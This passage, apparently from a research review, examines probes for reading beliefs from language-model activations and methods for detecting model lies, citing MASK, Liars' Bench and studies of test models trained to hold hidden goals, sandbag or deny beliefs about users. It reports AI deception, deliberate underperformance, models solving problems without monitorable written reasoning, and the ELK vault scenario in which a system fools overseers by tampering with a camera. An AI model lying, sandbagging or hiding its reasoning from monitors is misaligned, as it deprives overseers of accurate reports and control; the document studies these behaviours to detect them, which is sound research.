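2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. This gives a list of several thousand numbers for each statement.
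3. Average the lists for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, θ, is a direction that points from falsehood toward truth.
4. To read a new statement, subtract the overall average from its activations to get x. Multiply each number in x by the matching number in θ, add up the products, and convert the total, θ·x, to a number between 0 and 1:

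p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (1, 1). If one wording of the Fincher claim produced activations of (1.42, 3), x would be (0.42, 2), the total would be 0.84, and the probe would output 0.70. For another wording that produced (1.10, 3), it would output 0.55. Doubling θ would leave its direction unchanged but raise the first output from 0.70 to 0.84, so a probe's output isn't automatically on the same scale as a credence.

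Many researchers use logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. It adjusts θ to separate true training statements from false ones as well as possible. If the statements also vary in some other way, such as by topic, logistic regression may tilt θ to cancel the interference from that variation. This improves the separation, but θ may then no longer point along the direction in which the model represents truth.

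The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it can miss violations of the invariance norm. If a change of wording lowered every reading by 0.15, the AUC would stay the same.

A high AUC could also reflect how likely a sentence is rather than whether it is true. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. These probes did worse than chance on some statements that were likely but false, or unlikely but true. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to recognize true comparisons of numbers did much better. In the two larger models, they correctly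 classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe might create the pattern it seems to find. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on the randomized model. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. So these probes detect something the model learned, but it could be common belief instead of truth, because people agree about nearly all the statements that researchers use to train probes.

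### Finding beliefs without labels

All of these probes need someone to label the training statements as true or false, which is impossible for questions that nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the coherence norm that a believer's credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, whatever the right answer is.

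Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and treats the "No" texts likewise, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then gives the two texts readings p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts θ to minimize the average of

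loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the CCS loss is the coherence norm, which is zero when the readings sum to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second part penalizes the probe unless one of the readings is close to 0. Readings of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 1 and 0 have a loss of 0. Readings of 0.7 and 0.3 are also coherent, but they have a loss of 0.09. CCS therefore pushes the probe toward certainty even when the model is rightly unsure.

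To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss doesn't determine which side means "true", because swapping all the readings leaves it unchanged, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labeling was more accurate. On average over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS probes of the same model stayed above 82%.

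*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The readings always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The paper also proved that one can reverse a probe's answers to any set of questions without changing the loss, after correcting a slight bias toward low readings in the loss's second part.

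The proofs don't show that training will find such a probe, and a linear probe can't represent every property. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds when the prompts contain distractions. When they ended each movie review prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompts described a character, Alice, who dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers for those texts, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

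Testing more logical relations would rule out some distractions, but not a character's beliefs, which may be as coherent as the model's own. The dogmatist, who is certain of everything in one row of a truth table, passes every such test even if that row describes a world very different from ours. A probe could also track what is true in a consistent work of fiction. Coherence alone can't identify a belief, however many claims are included. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, but CCS was supposed to work without labels.

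### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something in a model's activations counts as a belief. All of them come in degrees.

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right about claims that the model ought to know.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey the probability axioms, extend to logical combinations of claims, and stay the same when someone rephrases a claim.
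- Uniformity: one way of reading the activations works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when working out what to write.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of what a probe measures, because researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to look up and that most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that some probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts scored only 40% to 60% once the statements included negations. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models. When they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, the probes beat chance on none of six topics for Llama 2 7B, but on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This only partly supports their explanation, because a probe can beat chance and still make many errors.

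Some evidence counts against uniformity, at least in smaller models. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. In Llama 2 70B, both kinds separated along the same direction.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with a person who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model should recommend the umbrella. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation probably plays the role of a belief. But nobody fully understands how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that shapes its output, so in more complicated cases it is hard to know how the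 output should change.

Making coherence a criterion is somewhat awkward if we also want to use probes to test the invariance norm. A reading that changes when someone rephrases a claim would count as evidence that the probe hasn't found a belief, and the probes that pass would make models look more coherent than they are. Hofweber and colleagues avoided a similar problem by not building coherence into the assent ratio. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria come in degrees, so they can allow some incoherence in a representation that does well on the other three, but Herrmann and Levinstein give no rule for how much.

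### Retraining the probe

When a probe fails on reworded statements, the model may not represent which of them are true, or it may represent the same information in a different direction. Training a new probe on the reworded statements helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe works, the information was present but the old probe did not detect it.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of synthetic dishonesty, fitted an "honesty direction" to one set of questions in five models and got AUCs of at least 0.9997. Without retraining, the same direction got AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. The direction clearly depended on the phrasing, but the result doesn't show whether the models' understanding of the questions did too.

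In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in several ways, and for each change they retrained the probes and tested them on text altered in the same way. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them, which reverses their truth value. They trained more than 2,000 probes in all, using four sets of statements and ten open models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

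They used three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which is the model's own probability of answering "true" rather than "false" after six examples. To compare different kinds of change, they measured how unfamiliar each version of the text was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with higher perplexity contained rarer phrases.

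On the original True-False statements, a set of short claims about subjects such as cities and animals, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As the text became less familiar, the AUC fell for all three. The slope of the decline was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). With the neural network, the decline was much steeper on MMLU, a set of exam questions, at −1.76. (Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1. The figures are best for comparing rates of decline, not for working out how far the AUC fell.)

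The slope also varied widely between models. With the neural network, it was only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B but −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. But P(True) became slightly more robust as the Llama models got larger, so the steeper slope need not mean that larger models have more fragile knowledge. Part of the difference might arise because a larger model's activations contain more numbers, which gives a neural network trained on the same statements more chances to fit accidental patterns.

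On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had answered correctly, the AUC started higher but fell about as fast, so the decline did not come mainly from questions that the model couldn't answer. Readings were not always more robust on familiar topics either. They held up well for sociology and marketing, but for high school world history they started high and fell sharply.

Translation and negation didn't fit the general pattern. Translation barely raised the perplexity but lowered the AUC more than such a small rise would predict. Negation affected neither, at least with the neural network. So when Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier probes failed on negations, the problem was probably in the trained probes, at least for a model like this one. Bao and colleagues had blamed the models, but they didn't retrain their probes on the negated statements, and their probes of the same model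 did better than chance on only four of the six topics.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is brittle. Their results show that less of it can be read from any one layer when the text is altered, even by a probe trained on the altered text. But typos can make a sentence hard to understand, and a reader who can't make out a claim should be less sure of it. The machine translations may also contain mistakes. They did not test ordinary paraphrase, the most relevant change, because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that are unusual but keep the same meaning.

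Retraining also makes it harder to compare readings of a single claim. Two probes trained on different wordings have different scales, so 0.70 from one and 0.55 from the other might reflect the same state. Testing the invariance norm directly would require a single probe trained on both wordings.

### Four explanations for a changed reading

Suppose a probe gives 0.70 to one wording of a claim and 0.55 to another. The accounts of belief suggest four explanations, which call for different tests.

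The probe may be poor because it learned something about the first wording that the second lacks. If so, a new probe trained on both wordings should give similar readings for each, and the model should answer equally well in both.

The belief may be available only under some wordings, as fragmentation predicts. A new probe would then find little under the second wording, and the model's answers would get worse too. A model that lacks the belief would give the same results, so the test needs a cue that helps the model retrieve it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, for example, giving models a list of answers solved their problem with reversed facts.

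The model may have two beliefs about the same thing under different guises, as people can about Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. If so, the same probe should work for both names, and the belief it measures under each name should guide the model's answers about that name. The two readings should converge once the prompt states that Twain was Clemens. This explanation is implausible for two paraphrases that the model reliably recognizes as having the same meaning.

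Finally, the model may have no belief for the probe to measure. The probe may detect a feature that happens to separate true statements from false ones but that the model never uses to decide what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less helpful to attribute beliefs to a model that has no representation meeting their criteria. Someone who infers beliefs from behavior alone could disagree, since Smolin and Wilder found, without looking inside the model, that one hidden number predicts many of its answers.

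Researchers usually need a causal intervention to distinguish these explanations, in which they change the activations and see how the answers change. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements and asked the model whether the statements were true. They measured how much of the normal gap between false and true statements this closed. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If adding θ raises the −0.6 to 0.5, it has closed 1.1 of a gap of 1.4, an effect of 0.79. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model treated the false statements as true ones.

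In Llama 2 13B, subtracting averages gave a direction with an effect of 0.85, while logistic regression on the same statements gave one with an effect of 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. So a probe can be accurate without having found the direction with the largest effect on the model. Another direction, which separated likely text from unlikely text, had an effect of 0.70 even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. Showing that a probe has found a belief therefore requires evidence of both its accuracy and its effect.

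A belief should also affect what the model infers. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moved the activations for premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" along a probe's direction. They found evidence that this influenced the probe's readings for conclusions such as "The children are wet." But the readings also often shifted when the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. A representation can therefore contribute to the model's reasoning and still respond to text that is irrelevant to the truth.

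| Explanation | A new probe trained on both wordings | The model's answers | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor probe | Similar readings for both | Equally good in both wordings | The new direction changes answers in both; the old one may work only in the first |
| Belief available only under some wordings | Little separation in the second wording | Worse in the second wording until a cue helps | Copying activations from the first wording improves answers in the second |
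| Two beliefs | Steady but different readings | Follow the reading for each wording | Changing one reading leaves the other alone until the model learns of the equivalence |
| No belief | May separate the training statements but not new subjects | No stable relation to the readings | Little or no effect in either wording |

Copied activations have to come from an early enough point in the computation. Marks and Tegmark found that some later activations encode the word "true" or "false" directly, so copying those would supply the answer. If an intervention has no effect, the model may still have a belief stored in a different layer or in several places at once.

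### Role-play and plausibility

Readings can also change because the model has started to play a character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, a factuality probe tended to read higher on false answers about chakras than on true ones. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

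Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe to keep working when a prompt tells the model to give opposite answers, so it wasn't simply detecting what the model was about to write. In one script, two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings flipped as the model took each part. The readings changed much less after science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction. The researchers interpret these changes as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. Steering the model along the same direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so an intervention that works for one prompt needs to be tested again on others.

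In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They compared false claims that each persona would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the model on these claims and tested whether it used them in later reasoning.

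Prompting models to play a persona, or training them on examples of the persona's answers, changed what they said but hardly moved the readings. Open Character Training, which trains a model more thoroughly on a character's voice and worldview, had a larger effect. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

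| Training | Rise in the reading for false claims | Stands by the claims when challenged | Reasons from the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a persona's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its reading covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while its other two figures cover a wider range of claims. Still, a model trained on a persona's answers can fluently defend the aether in character and then back down when first challenged, which suggests that training mostly changed what the model says.

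These small shifts are hard to reconcile with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw, which also happened without any training. The two studies used different models and claims, and took their readings at different points, one after a yes-or-no answer and the other at the end of a statement. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn, so position alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

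Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and that the false claims their personas would have accepted sound plausible. Their figures make this a serious concern. After training on a persona's answers, the average probe reading for these claims was 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. The average was therefore already about 0.38 in the original model, without a persona, which is more than a third of the way from false to true.

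The readings are somewhat related to the model's behavior. The model stood by about 27% of claims whose readings were one standard deviation above average, and 7% of those one standard deviation below. But the model might be slower to give up a plausible claim than an absurd one without believing either. A better test would use true and false claims that sound equally plausible, and check whether the probe still distinguishes them and whether shifting its reading changes what the model infers.

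## Lie detection when belief depends on wording

A model that plays Darwin and defends the luminiferous aether says something false, but whether it lies depends on what it believes. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) adds the usual condition that the speaker intends the listener to accept the assertion as true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoids the difficult question of intention and looks for any statement the model believes is false. Even a true statement can meet this definition. If a model believes a shop closes at five but tells a customer it closes at six, it has said something it believes is false, even if the shop has just changed its closing time to six.

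### One sentence, several explanations

Suppose the shop really does close at five, and the model says six. The model may be lying, but there are other explanations:

- Error: the model believes that the shop closes at six.
- Role-play: the user asked for a scene in which a shopkeeper says so.
- Reflex: someone trained the model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and this customer is named Alice.
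- Inconsistency: the model answers "five" to "When does the shop close?" and "six" to "What time does the shop shut?", with no reason to mislead anyone.

A lie detector may need only a model's activations or a transcript to classify a statement as a lie, but the people who train the detector and check its results also need a baseline, which is separate evidence of what the model believes.

The model that misleads Alice comes from the experiments in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares it to an opossum that plays dead. The opossum misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what they expect the opponent to conclude. These two kinds of behavior can be hard to tell apart. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or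 may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could check whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, researchers can change what a model has been told about its listener and see whether the false statement changes too.

Role-play is harder to classify. Many tests put the model in a fictional situation that encourages deception, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that goes along with this intends to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case the model is being honest even though it contradicts what it said in another conversation.

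### Where the baseline comes from

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the claim, such as a search result. The model may assert the claim once a minimal change to the prompt removes the pressure to deny it. Or the model may have done well in training that required learning it. Only the second kind involves asking the model a neutral question, but wording can matter for the others too. The reversal curse shows that a model can learn a fact in training and still be able to use it only in some wordings.

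MASK relies mainly on neutral questions to measure what a model believes. It has 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement. Separately, the model answers a neutral question about the claim three times, and for yes-or-no claims it also answers two indirect questions. Another language model converts all the answers to a common form. MASK counts the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o about its answers in a way meant to take it out of its role, its admissions and denials of lying matched these labels in 83.6% of cases.

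If the neutral answers disagree with each other, Ren and colleagues record that the model has "no belief" and do not count a lie, whatever it answered under pressure. This is fair to a model that is merely confused. But the example still counts in the honesty score, which is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lied. Suppose one model lies about 40 claims out of 100, and another gives the same answers under pressure but has inconsistent neutral answers for 10 of those 40 claims. The first scores 60% for honesty and the second 70%, so a model can get a higher honesty score by being less consistent.

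One of the main results is that, across 27 models, the honesty score tended to fall as training compute rose, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, so part of the apparent decline in honesty could be due to their having more stable beliefs to contradict. Leaving out the inconsistent examples, as Ren and colleagues do in another analysis, would remove this effect.

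The checks are also better at catching random answers than at catching sensitivity to wording. A model that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another will give three matching answers to whichever wording the researchers repeat. The indirect questions may expose the inconsistency, but they cover only yes-or-no claims. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, one category of MASK examples has no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the facts.

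Random variation can also produce false labels. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with access to the correct answers. One of the original rules counted an answer as sycophantic, and therefore as a lie, if the model switched to the user's opinion. But mentioning an opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random. If it changes five answers toward the user's opinion and five away from it, the rule labels the first five as lies, even though the model may not have lied in any of them.

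Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and others, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. In the simplest case, researchers instruct a model to deceive, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model otherwise gets that question right. The baseline for identifying a lie is therefore the model's correct answer to the question as the researchers happened to word it.

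In the hardest part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though they have been shown to know them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the reply "I do not know the answer." is a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. In the full set of replies, checking whether a reply denies knowledge ranks lies above honest answers with an AUC of 0.916, but this check can't separate lies from honest answers when the replies are identical. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction in the activations by contrasting questions that a model could answer with questions that nobody could. It separated the identically worded lies and honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third.

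### Models with verified beliefs

Researchers can also train a model to have a secret and deny it, but then they need to show that the model believes what it denies. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might just learn the reply. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such test models and found limited evidence that the models in most of them had the necessary beliefs. The developers of one family, which underperforms on purpose ("sandbagging"), had noted that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

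Cooney and colleagues trained 13 test models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning before answering. One of the test models assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form "allée". When asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then says that it has no information.

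The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks. Among the models trained to assume a gender, Qwen 3.5 did so in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The belief was relevant to these tasks but not strictly necessary, so even a model that firmly held it might have scored below 100%. Models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. These results are better evidence of belief than the answer to one neutral question, because they show the belief affecting answers to requests that don't mention it.

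Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors:

- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning but not the system prompt (the developer's instructions), and rates its confidence that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe reads the activations during the answer. Its training examples are statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the activations when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
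- The unrelated-questions detector, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the token probabilities. It relies on the hypothesis that a model answers differently after lying.

They first tested the detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Prompts induced the models to lie about trivia that they had answered correctly when asked neutrally. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

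The results on the 13 trained models were much worse. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Its median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions. The judge scored 0.82.

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, for example, has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, even if a lower threshold would work much better.

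The judge's score is also too favorable, because the judge reads the reasoning and the test kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test that requires such proof therefore leaves out lies that no available method can detect.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable source of evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One sign is that models can solve harder problems without written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra, working this way, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes,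 compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. If a model can lie without writing down what it believes, its reasoning no longer gives the judge evidence or the researchers a baseline.

The wording of the follow-up question makes some difference. Cooney and colleagues trained separate versions of the Did-You-Lie probe with "Did you lie in the last message?", "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" On prompted lies, the probes' median balanced accuracies were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. The gap was larger for some models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the scores were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. For other models, one of the alternative questions gave a higher score than the first.

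### What the detectors learn

The wording used to train a probe can matter much more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on unfinished statements such as "The blue whale is the...", each preceded by an instruction to behave honestly or deceptively. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. With a standard instruction to act as an honest or deceptive person, the AUC on MASK's examples about well-known facts was 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697, but the researchers identified the best instructions from the test results.

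A detector can also learn something unrelated to lying. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that worked from numerical summaries of text. It caught 89% of cases when the examples came from different models, but only 2% when the researchers controlled for which model had written them, because it had learned to recognize the models.

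Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The models' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. One explanation they consider is that the pressure prompts sometimes changed the models' beliefs. The labels would then be wrong in those cases, and the detectors would have learned to spot a change of context. Detectors can also generalize poorly when the activations do contain the information they need. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play and got an AUC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading. When they restricted the probe to patterns in the activations that a language model had judged likely to generalize, the AUC rose to 0.881. The same method helped much less with sandbagging, where the AUC rose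 from 0.606 to 0.662.

Using data from Liars' Bench, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to more of a model's layers did not always help with detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie, but larger probes did help.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and more varied training data. Their 163,016 conversations mostly contain statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so the labels don't depend on guessing what a particular model believes. They also tested the probes on lies that the conversation alone could not reveal. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. The probe was not trained on these denials, so it is less likely to have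 merely recognized the models, as Lin and colleagues' detector did.

They also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of these eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms in mathematics. These figures are encouraging, but harder cases might have lowered them, since the test included only lies that a judge had detected from the reasoning and honest denials that the judge had cleared. A simpler method, comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying that its answer was untruthful, did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

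The mathematics result may not be due to a flaw in the probe. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model might not believe that it underperforms. If so, its earlier denials weren't lies, although the researchers had labeled them as lies.

The model they trained shows the same problem more clearly. When its instructions describe the user as a business customer, it steers questions about renting computer chips toward a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies having this goal. When they describe the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues think one might say that when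 the model is talking to a free customer, it believes it has no hidden goal. On that view, the same network is lying when it denies the goal to a business customer but honest when it gives a free customer the same denial.

### Labeling a hundred false assertions

Suppose a model makes 100 false assertions under pressure, and researchers later ask about each claim in two neutral wordings, A and B. The model rejects 60 of the claims in both wordings and accepts 20 in both. Of the remaining 20, it rejects 15 only in wording A and 5 only in wording B, accepting each in the other wording.

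The researchers count 60 + 15 = 75 lies if they use only wording A, and 60 + 5 = 65 if they use only wording B. The totals differ by 10, although 20 assertions get different labels under the two wordings. If those 20 had split evenly, both totals would have been 70, and the labels would still have differed for all 20.

The researchers could apply any of three reasonable rules to the claims whose answers depend on wording. They could require a stable belief and count a lie only if the model rejects the claim in both wordings. They could judge each assertion by what the model believes in the wording it was using. They could also leave these cases unlabeled. For the table, suppose that in 12 of the 20 cases the model made its assertion in the wording in which it rejects the claim.

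| Assertions | Neutral answer in A | Neutral answer in B | Require a stable belief | Use the wording of the assertion | Withhold the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Rejects | Rejects | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| 20 | Accepts | Accepts | Error | Error | Error |
| 15 | Rejects | Accepts | Not a lie | Depends on the wording used | No label |
| 5 | Accepts | Rejects | Not a lie | Depends on the wording used | No label |
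| Lies counted | | | 60 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 60 of 80 |

Requiring a stable belief before calling a statement a lie avoids accusing confused models of lying, but it misses lies about things a model knows only under some wordings. If a model could tell that a claim was false as worded and asserted it anyway, the fact that it would have made a mistake under another wording is a weak defense. The rule also favors inconsistent models, as MASK's honesty score does. Training a model to answer consistently might not fix this, because it might only hide the contradictions.

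Judging an assertion by what the model believes under that wording works well when one thing has two names. Suppose a model knows that Mark Twain was born in Missouri but mistakenly believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Ohio. If it says that Clemens was born in Ohio, it is wrong but not lying. Cooney and colleagues' definition is similar, because it requires the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. Some earlier work accepted a contrary belief in any context. The rule misses dishonesty spread across contexts. An auditor who talked to the Bird Labs model as a free customer would find only honest denials, even though the model was deceiving business customers.

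Lying is difficult to detect when a model's beliefs depend on wording. The pressure to lie is part of the prompt, so removing it to ask a neutral question changes the wording. If the pressure prompt had changed the model's belief, the neutral question would give the wrong baseline. Within the original prompt, the model's only answer is the assertion in dispute, so researchers have to rely on its reasoning or a probe, and they need a separate baseline to know whether to trust those.

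Withholding the label avoids these guesses but leaves out the cases in which it is hardest to tell a lie from confusion. Suppose a detector is right about 72 of the 80 labeled assertions, or 90%. If it does no better than a coin flip on the 20 unlabeled ones, its accuracy on all 100 is about 82%, but the researchers can't discover this without labels. They should at least report how many cases they left out. When the two wordings differ only in the letters on the answer options, withholding the label is still the safest choice, because neither answer is better evidence of what the model believes.

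## Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers need to know what a model believes before they can label a false statement as a lie. It also helps to know what is true, but they may know neither when the model understands more than they do. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about matters its questioners cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a vault.

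### The vault and the reporter

A computer system guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, traps and sensors. It uses a predictor, a model that takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterward. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly, then carries it out. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief in and put a picture of the diamond on a screen in front of the camera, so that the video would look perfect.

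To predict that video, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so its computation must contain information about the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when the video would fool them.

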